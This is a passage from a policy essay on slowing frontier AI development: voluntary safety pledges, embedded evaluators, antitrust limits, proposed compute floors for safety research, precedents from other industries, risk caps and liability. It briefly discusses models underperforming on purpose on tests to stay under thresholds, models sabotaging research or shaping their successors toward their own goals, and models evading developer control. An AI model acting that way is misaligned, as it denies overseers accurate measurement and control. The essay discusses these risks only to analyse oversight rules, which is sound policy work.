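Amodei thinks voluntary steps spread through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This gives companies a selfish reason to be careful, because good researchers are scarce. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic tries to lead on safety by racing to build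 superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to compete on both.

Only one case is available to test the theory. Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators in September, and on 16 November OpenAI announced that it was bringing in outside researchers to assess the safety of its models. This is consistent with a race to the top, but California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face attack, and an accord between AI companies and the White House had recommended similar steps in September. Legal and political pressure may have influenced OpenAI's decision more than job applicants did.

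### Writing a promise that can be checked

The Superalignment case suggests that a better promise would state the total, the period and the kinds of work that count. For example, a company could promise safety research at least 15% of its research compute, measured in chip hours every quarter, with monitoring and security reported separately. If its research compute tripled, the minimum for safety research would triple too. The company couldn't put off the spending until the last year of the pledge, and outsiders would know within months if it fell short.

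A company's promise should also specify who controls the chips. OpenAI's safety researchers had to ask for compute that the company had already promised them, and the people who could refuse were also responsible for its other research and its products. A company could assign the chips to the safety team at the start of the quarter and require a written decision from the board to take them back. A manager under pressure would then have to take compute away from safety openly, rather than just turn down a request.

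Anthropic's 6% figure for one week in July shows that a developer can calculate its safety share, but checking a promise would require that figure every quarter, calculated the same way each time. A listed company could include it in the regular reports it files for investors, where a false figure could expose the company to lawsuits. That would give the figure more legal weight than it has in an essay or interview, although the definition of safety research would still leave room to relabel other work as safety.

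It matters whether a company promises to delay until a set date or until it meets a standard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in The Next Web that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. Anthropic's delay is closer to her idea than OpenAI's two-week pause, because Anthropic says it will wait longer if the work is not done. But Anthropic has not given outsiders a precise standard, so it will judge for itself whether it has met one.

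### Evaluators inside the company

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the companies should be left to judge themselves. He agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money leads to bad outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Even if Amodei is sincere, the same people would be setting the limit on the pace of development, profiting from it and reporting whether they had complied.

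In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give teams from independent organisations continuing access similar to an employee's. The teams would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of their training process. He called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work on site alongside a bank's staff. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

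An evaluator with this access could check most of the claims in the table above. Records from the system that assigns jobs to chips would show when pre-training started and how much compute each team used. Project plans and interviews would show whether the 100 transferred employees had really changed their work. Evaluators could also check whether Anthropic is following the rule it announced in November, to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic currently decides which projects count as safety, as Tech Trenches complains.

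There is some evidence that outsiders invited in by a company can report things it might prefer to keep quiet. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought help from AI was much of the reason. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But METR measured how fast capabilities were improving, and nobody has published a similar outside review of a safety budget.

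The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can punish the bank, while a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The evaluators may be lenient in the hope of being invited back. A company could reduce this problem by paying for several years in advance and letting the evaluators publish their conclusions without its approval, except for details that would help thieves or attackers. If it ended the arrangement early, it should have to say so publicly, because otherwise the public couldn't tell whether the evaluators were silent because all was well or because they had gone.

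OpenAI's arrangement may not go as far. TheWrap reports that outside researchers from METR and Apollo Research, a similar organisation, will independently evaluate the safety of OpenAI's models. They could do that without seeing how the company divides its compute.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears losing ground can promise to act only if its rivals do the same. In the earlier two-company example, a company loses nothing by making this promise, because it is no worse off than before if its rival refuses to join.

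If a promise depends on every company joining, one refusal releases them all. Tech Trenches described an earlier conditional promise by Anthropic as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up. If five companies decide independently and each has an 80% chance of joining, a promise that needs all five takes effect only 33% of the time. A promise that needs at least four takes effect 74% of the time, but if only four join, they have to accept some risk from the fifth.

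Companies could also make the amount they commit depend on how many others join. One might promise 10% of its research compute to safety whatever happens, 20% if two of its main rivals match it, and a third if all of them do. Each new member would then increase what the others gave. The unconditional 10% would let outsiders see whether the company keeps a small promise before they rely on a large one.

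Conditional promises need even better checks than ordinary ones, because each company must know whether the condition has been met. The companies now know far too little about each other to tell. Altman was asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and he said he didn't know and that "they also don't really know what we're doing". Evaluators shared by several companies could confirm to each one that the others were complying, without revealing the others' research or exact budgets.

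OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). When Amodei announced a delay in model training, OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails the same day (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Altman and Brockman's statement proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. But agreeing that the industry needs limits commits a company to much less than matching a rival's six-week delay would.

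### When an agreement looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to slow down together may also break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to release models later, or to give customers less compute, buyers would get less and probably pay more.

A safety motive is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous engineering work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is unsafe. AI companies could argue that a limit on training runs is different from a ban on price competition, but they would have little reason to be confident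 of winning. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree on. Companies that hire the same evaluators, or use the same definition of safety research in their accounts, can still compete on price, quality and speed. Agreeing on the share of research that goes to safety is riskier, because it limits how each company divides its research, though each could still choose its total budget. A shared release timetable or a cap on capability research comes closest to the restrictions on output that antitrust authorities look for.

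A company acting alone avoids the antitrust problem, as Anthropic did with its delay. Conditional promises are harder to classify. If one company announces that it will give safety a third of its research compute provided its rivals do too, and they then announce the same, a court might see independent decisions or an offer that the others accepted. The clearer the condition and the better the companies can check each other's compliance, the more the arrangement resembles an agreement. The companies could ask the antitrust authorities for their view before signing anything, but encouragement from officials does not generally exempt competitors from the law. The stricter joint limits would probably require a government to impose them or Congress to grant an exemption.

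## Could a law set a minimum safety share?

A government can require competitors to do what antitrust law may forbid them to agree on. But no AI law in force appears to require a developer to spend a set share of its resources on safety. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to assess and disclose risks but let them decide how much to spend on safety. The nearest thing to a legal spending minimum is a bill that a California state senator announced in October 2026.

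### State and European law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) describes catastrophic risks as those that could lead to at least 50 deaths, over $1 billion in losses from damage or theft, or the release of a biological or chemical weapon. A company with a very small safety budget can comply as long as it publishes its plan and follows it.

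SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so lawmakers would have to add new powers before it could support a spending rule. An earlier California bill required them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, thinks audits could return under the next governor. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety recommendations, including outside evaluations and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

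New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not set a budget for this work, but companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money and compute appropriate to the risks. Those are the three units for measuring safety spending, but the code doesn't specify how much of each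 is appropriate. A regulator could use the promise against a company with almost no safety staff, but hardly against one that spends 6% on safety instead of a third.

The October bill, Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, is more direct. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that it would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and submit to independent verification. The report does not give the percentage or specify whether it is a share of money, compute or staff, and it is inconsistent about whether Becker had already introduced the bill or was about to. California's decision could matter well beyond the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes that point about how the state implements SB 53.

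### Congress and the companies

Members of Congress have mostly proposed tests, audits and reports. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and its duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) summarises a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported in October.

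Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty of care in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. This might influence budgets indirectly, because if officials came to expect a certain level of safety work from a reasonable developer, one that did much less would have to explain why. But Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

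Even groups that want much stricter regulation have asked for measures other than a minimum safety share. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits as the minimum for a federal law. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), leaves out spending.

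The companies' own proposals are similar. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to require evaluations of severe risks, public safety frameworks, yearly audits, protection of unreleased models and incident reports. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

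Amodei went further in his November essay, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using new models to build their successors, and safety standards that rise with capability. The risk assessments would apply to the start of training and to internal use as well as to public release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). None of the five principles sets a minimum share of spending for safety, though the embedded evaluators could check whether a company met one. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

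Some of these proposals measure spending, but only to decide which companies to regulate. The FRONTIER Act ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one of its sponsors. The framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. To enforce a threshold like that, officials have to define AI research spending and check what companies report. They would then have the denominator of a safety share and would need only the numerator, safety spending, which is harder to define and check.

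A federal law could also remove a state's spending floor. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier risks, which might well include Becker's. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so California might keep a spending floor but lose the rules for verifying it. In a later essay, Amodei proposed making federal law a minimum that states could exceed in many areas.

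For now, a state law looks more likely than a federal one, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that states may move faster. Donald Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau and colleagues, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

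### Seventy per cent for customers, twenty-five for safety

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal is the most developed design for a floor. It would require a developer to use at least 70% of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The table shows these floors applied to the invented company, with the pace of its capability research estimated using Gan's assumption that pace scales with the square root of compute.

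| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a 5% safety floor | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100% |
| 25% safety floor, customers unchanged | 30 | 25 | 45 | 77% |
| 70% customer floor, safety unchanged | 25 | 5 | 70 | 71% |
| Both floors | 5 | 25 | 70 | 32% |

Either floor alone leaves capability research with at least half of its present compute. Together they cut it by 90%, and safety gets five times as much compute as capability. In this combination, a 25% floor is much stricter than the scientists' one third, despite the lower percentage, because it comes with a limit on all research.

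The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of imposing both floors once companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In its model, the floors give developers much more time during the takeoff, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak.

Gan's simpler equations suggest that an 18-month takeoff would last about 28 months if capability research got 5 units and safety research contributed the equivalent of another 5, as the AI Futures Project assumes it would. Without that contribution, the takeoff would last about 33 months. The square root is a guess even for small cuts, and applying it to a 90% cut is a large extrapolation. If 28 months is roughly right, the 10-month delay is close to the year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted.

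The customer floor is meant partly to keep companies earning money, but revenue would rise by only 4% if every developer moved from 45 to 70 units for customers. With the price elasticity of 1.1 used earlier, prices would have to fall by about a third to sell the extra units. The floor would also tie research to sales. If customers wanted only 35 units, the invented company could use at most 15 for research, and half its chips would stand idle. A start-up with no product could do no research, so the law would have to exempt small developers or give them time to find customers.

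### How auditors would enforce the floors

The AI Futures Project wants independent or government auditors to work inside the companies with the same access as privileged employees. For the customer floor, they would check that the work was really for outsiders. Otherwise, a developer could count capability research as customer service by paying an outside firm to run its models, produce training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the group would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to verify the split if penalties were harsh enough.

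For the safety floor, auditors would mostly check that the company had published the research, and secret work would not count. The invented company already meets the starting level of about 5%. Anthropic spent an estimated 4% of its compute bill on safety in the first half of 2026, so it would have needed roughly $90 million more safety compute in that period to meet the floor.

The government would also measure how capable the companies' models were, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors. If capability grew faster than officials wanted, they could raise the customer floor from 70% to 80%. Under the proposal, the measure could be a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors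 could detect this by briefly retraining a model to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI review the company's research records.

The AI Futures Project has many doubts about its own plan, which it calls tentative and says it put together in about a week. Companies could produce large amounts of training data before the floors took effect, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so 5% of compute would achieve more each year. Most of the time the floors gain would also come early in the takeoff, when the group thinks time is less valuable. It thinks limits on risk itself would be a better rule if a government could run them well.

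Its members also disagree about when to begin. They are confident that strict floors would be right from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onwards, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think strict floors would clearly do good today, while others think the effect would be neutral or slightly positive. All support trying something moderate immediately, such as a safety floor of 5% to 20%. They assume the federal government would enforce the rules, but think a state might be able to enforce some of them.

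### Health insurers and the cost of care

Nobody has tried a spending floor on an AI company, but governments have set them in other fields. The US health reform of 2010 requires insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and quality improvement in plans for individuals and small employers, and 85% in plans for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers.

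Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and spends $74 million on care. Under an 80% minimum, it owes a $6 million refund. It could avoid the refund by cutting premiums to $92.5 million, as the rule's supporters hoped, or by letting its spending on care rise to $80 million. In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), the economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone compared insurers by how far below the minimum they had been before the rule. Medical claims rose almost one for one with that distance, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market. Premiums did not change.

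So the rule moved the ratio by raising the cost of claims. Higher claims could mean more treatment for patients or higher prices for the same treatment, and the ratio would be the same in both cases. A safety floor would create a similar incentive. If the law required one third of research compute to go to safety, each extra unit used for safety would let the company use two more for capability research. A company in a hurry could meet the requirement by running the same safety experiment ten times. This would waste chips but save the time of its best researchers, who may be scarcer.

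The comparison is weaker on two points. The AI rule would be harder to enforce because an AI company does most of its safety research in-house, while insurers pay doctors and hospitals, whose bills an auditor can check. But the insurance rule also limits an insurer's margin to a share of premiums, so the insurer can earn more in the long run if care becomes more expensive. A safety floor does not limit profit, so a developer would have no reason to waste compute beyond the required amount.

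### India's two per cent

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires large companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. It covers any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, it has had to hand over the unspent money or face a fine.

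Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared firms above and below these thresholds, before and after the law took effect in 2014. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018), they found that the law substantially increased social spending among the firms it covered, but that large firms that had been spending more than 2% cut back. Those firms may have come to see 2% as enough, or their spending may have stopped setting them apart once the law required it of everyone.

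The same could happen in AI, where one or two developers may spend a much larger share on safety than the rest. Suppose four companies of equal size have safety shares of 2%, 2%, 2% and 10%, an average of 4%. A 5% floor raises the average to 6.25% if the company at 10% stays there, but only to 5% if it drops to the minimum. More than half of the gain is then lost, and the company that drops may be the one whose safety research was most useful.

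A law could forbid companies to let their safety share fall below its past level, but that would penalize companies that had devoted a larger share to safety and reward those that cut safety spending before the law passed. Publishing every company's share seems a better way to preserve the incentive to exceed the minimum, because recruits and customers could see which companies do.

India's social spending law excludes a company's normal business, so the spending it requires differs from safety research. A bank that builds a school gets little from it apart from goodwill, while a developer that makes its models safer also protects itself from accidents and lawsuits, so AI companies have more reason to stay above a minimum. The Indian study also covers the years when firms could explain a shortfall instead of spending the rest, so it can't show how they respond to a strict minimum. Basing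 the minimum on profit would be a bad choice for AI, because a developer that loses money would owe nothing however fast it was building stronger models.

### Ethics money in the Human Genome Project

The third precedent involves public money. When James Watson took charge of the US government's genome research in 1988, he announced that part of the budget would go to studying the ethical and social questions the work would raise. The National Institutes of Health first set aside 3%, then 5%, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, which paid for a smaller part of the project, committed 3%.

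This set-aside created a field by paying for research on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination by employers and insurers, which gave scholars a reason to build careers on these subjects. It is much harder to say whether it changed what happened, because there was no second genome project without an ethics budget to compare it with. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no good way of turning research into policy. Congress did pass a law against genetic discrimination in 2008, 18 years after the ethics programme began, but it might have done so anyway.

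Sequencing DNA was not dangerous in itself, so the ethicists did not have to make it safer and could work separately from the laboratories. Much AI safety research, by contrast, needs access to the newest models and the people who train them. The agencies also controlled the money and could award 5% of it to ethics researchers, whereas an AI law would have to control how companies spend their own money. The genome rule is a better guide to the part of the one-third proposal that concerns public funders, which a science agency could adopt now without auditing any company.

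### Whom to cover and what to count

As the Chinese tax programme shows, firms arrange their accounts to end up on the better side of a sharp threshold. If a law covered only companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, a company that raised its spending from $990 million to $1.01 billion would suddenly owe a safety share on the whole amount. A drafter could avoid this by applying the floor only to spending above $1 billion, as higher income tax rates apply only to income above a threshold. With a 15% floor, a company that spends $1.2 billion would then owe $30 million of safety research instead of $180 million. The law should also add up the spending of affiliated companies, or a developer could split itself in two to reduce what it owes.

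Compute is easier to verify than money. A company that owns its data centres decides what to charge its own safety team for chips, and could meet a money target by doubling the price. But a target set in chip hours has a loophole too. Suppose a new chip does four times the work of an old one, and a developer gives its safety team 25 of every 100 chip hours, all on old chips, while capability research gets the other 75 on new ones. The safety team then gets 25% of the chip hours but only 7.7% of the computing work. The law would have to count the work a chip can do, or give newer chips more weight.

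A compute floor would not cover safety research that depends mainly on people, so a law might add a smaller requirement for staff. A staff requirement would be harder to check, and with so few experienced researchers it could start a bidding war in which companies met their quotas by hiring from universities and non-profits. It seems wiser to begin with a compute floor and require companies only to report their safety staff.

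Using research compute as the denominator would mean the safety budget doesn't have to grow whenever customers use more. But a company could shrink the denominator by calling some of its research customer service, so the AI Futures Project's rules on outside data would matter here too. A law could treat all compute as research unless a paying outsider had used it. Developers now rent chips from each other, so the law would also need a rule for rented chips. It would make sense to count them only for the company that runs its work on them, so that the same chip doesn't appear in two denominators.

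The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside non-profits. Outsiders are freer to publish bad news, and a company that lacks good safety projects could support someone who has them. But the law would have to specify how to value the donations. Anthropic earns almost $7 of revenue per dollar of compute used to serve paying customers, so if it could count donated access to Claude at the price customers pay, it would meet a $700 million obligation with about $100 million of compute. Counting donations by the compute they use would prevent this. The recipients would also have to be independent of the donor, or a company could set up a friendly institute and donate to that.

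Outsiders need more than a single percentage to check a company's safety share. A useful quarterly report would list the compute used for capability research, safety research, monitoring and serving customers separately, and include the auditor's opinion. Companies will object that this would show rivals when a large training run begins, so the regulator could receive the figures immediately and publish them six months later.

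### Penalties and work abroad

A fixed fine would probably be too small. Hawley's bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for breaking its testing rules, or $365 million a year. Reaching a one-third safety share with newly bought compute would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or nearly $5 billion a year, so a company facing only the minimum fine would save money by paying it. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be negligible. Even the EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's recent rate of sales, less than half the yearly cost of the compute.

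The insurance rule is a better model because the refund grows with the shortfall. A law could require a developer that fell $2 billion short to pay $2.5 billion into a fund for outside safety research. Missing the target would always cost more than meeting it, and the money would still go to safety. Insurers also calculate their ratio over three years so that one bad year doesn't distort it. AI spending can grow fivefold in a year, so a period that long would let a company postpone its safety work until the end. Four quarters would be long enough to smooth out the jump in spending when a training run starts.

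A floor that counted only domestic compute would encourage companies to move capability research abroad. Suppose the invented company faces a floor of 25% of total compute and moves 40 of its 100 units, all used for capability research, to a foreign subsidiary. Its obligation falls from 25 units to 15, although it does as much capability research as before. The law should therefore count the whole corporate group's compute worldwide and apply to any developer that sells its models in the country. The EU AI Act already applies to foreign companies that put their models on the European market. Auditors would need access to the foreign data centres, and the law could make that access a condition of selling the models at home.

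A minimum safety share would be harder for California to set than for Congress, because a state has less freedom to regulate what happens elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. The ruling helps a state that wants to set conditions for selling AI models. But the pork law concerned how farmers produced the meat on sale, while a spending floor concerns a company's whole research budget, including work on models it may never sell in California. A developer that did not want to disclose its finances would have a reasonable case against the law in court.

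## Would other rules work better than a spending ratio?

Even a spending floor that survived every lawsuit would control only how much companies spend on safety, while the public cares about how much danger remains. A company that spends half of its research compute on safety would meet a one-to-one ratio, but it could still cause a disaster if it let a new model run its data centres unmonitored. A company that spends 3% on safety and builds only models that read X-rays would fall below almost any floor, even though it is close to harmless.

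The AI Futures Project accepts this objection. It considers its own floors of 70% for customers and 25% for safety an imperfect proxy for risk. Other rules would limit the risk itself, restrict how companies use AI in research, or make harm more expensive. To compare these rules, we can ask what someone would have to measure, how companies could game the rule, whether it would fund safety research that takes years to become useful, and how much it would depend on a competent and fair regulator.

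### One per cent a month

Under the AI Futures Project's preferred rule, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. They would have to judge in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid companies to let that average exceed a limit. To stay below the limit, a company would need a convincing safety case, the documented argument that its systems are safe enough.

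The group's example is a limit of roughly 1% a month, meant to lower the 75% risk of a full-speed, 18-month takeoff to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, or 54 company-months, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup> = 42%.

But the rule would also slow the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 30 months instead, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a limit of about 0.6% a month. The rule would therefore also need to limit total risk, or companies could stay within the monthly limit while running more risk overall.

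Even a risk of 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the disaster would be far worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, but thinks companies might struggle to get the risk down even to 1% while their models improve so quickly.

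A risk limit rewards precautions that a spending floor doesn't count, such as choosing a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, or avoiding training methods that make a model's reasoning harder to read. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor serve the model's own goals, a risk limit would require the company to withdraw the model or show that it could contain it. Under a spending floor, the company could keep using the model as long as it used enough compute for safety research.

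The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk directly. Assessors would first have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. They could choose an early sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, or a late one, such as a billion deaths, by which point governments might no longer be able to act. Assessors would also be slow to learn from experience that an estimate was wrong. A company with a true risk of 1% a month would have a 61% chance of going 50 months without a disaster, and one with a 2% risk would still have a 36% chance. Fifty months without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that a company had kept to the limit.

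The choice of assessors could decide the result. Suppose three of them estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. With equal weights, the average is 1.9%, and the company has to slow down. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two, the average is 0.8%, and the company can continue. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and a hostile government could choose strict ones to hurt a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks compute rules are safer in this respect. An official could take a bribe to ignore a violation of a compute rule, but records of how the company used its chips could expose the corruption. Proving that a risk estimate was biased is much harder.

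Anthropic has reason to care who can halt a model. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington, DC could order one. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

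This is also a limit on risk, but a much narrower one. It covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and a judge might not consider a 1% monthly chance of disaster "imminent". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That House bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

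### Only older models for AI research

A government could instead limit which models companies use to build new ones. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing a model to work on AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

This rule slows research more when AI is improving faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every nine months, researchers would have to use models that handle tasks half as long as the newest ones can. If it doubles every month, the permitted models would handle tasks only 1/512 as long. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow research only slightly.

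An age limit would allow faster progress than compute floors early in a takeoff and slower progress later, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give the rest of society more time to adapt.

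Auditors could check when a model finished training, but they would also have to decide which uses count as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask the newest model to speed up a customer service program, then use the same improvement in training. A company could also follow the rule but give an old model better tools, which would make it more capable without changing its training date.

The age limit would not fund any safety research, and could slow it down by denying safety teams the best models. Exempting safety research would help, but it would bring back the problem of telling safety and capability work apart. The AI Futures Project suggests combining the age limit with a safety floor. Companies could then use AI for safety research only on the compute reserved for it, and would have to publish what they found.

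### Waiting for a danger threshold

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, published a plan that would shift resources only if automated AI research became too dangerous. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from this research. If a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider encouraging it to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

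The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, so the plan could include a spending ratio for use only in an emergency. Fist and colleagues do not think the current level of automation justifies using it. Slowing AI could delay medical cures and economic growth, and the evidence on whether automation is speeding up progress is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that a faster trend began with its Mythos models, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

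A plan that takes effect only at an agreed threshold could attract support from people who disagree about the danger. People who expect AI research to stay under control would expect the plan never to take effect, and people who fear an explosion of capability would have a response ready. Fist and colleagues also want policies to cost little if the risks prove unlikely. A small spending floor might meet that standard, but one-to-one matching would not.

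Waiting is risky because officials may notice too late. In Fist and colleagues' most worrying case, jumps in capability as large as Mythos could happen every week or even every day. A company could reassign chips that quickly, but it couldn't find experienced safety researchers to use them in that time. Companies could also make their models underperform on tests to stay below the threshold.

CAISI could start some safety research earlier, because the plan would let it subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. But the proposed budget of at least $84 million a year would also have to cover CAISI's other work. Anthropic spent about that much every two to three days on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, based on its accounts. The plan also depends heavily on the government. Fist and colleagues think managing the pace of rapid progress would be impossible without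 a public authority that companies, politicians and other countries trust.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability doesn't require anyone to forecast a disaster, because courts judge the harm after it happens. It has some support from both parties in Washington. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

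A company can reduce what it pays in damages without reducing harm, for example by destroying records of its negligence. Under a negligence rule, developers could also limit their liability by keeping the industry's best practices weak, because courts tend to compare a company's conduct with those practices. Trout prefers strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. But no standard can make owners pay more than they have, and no one could sue after human extinction.

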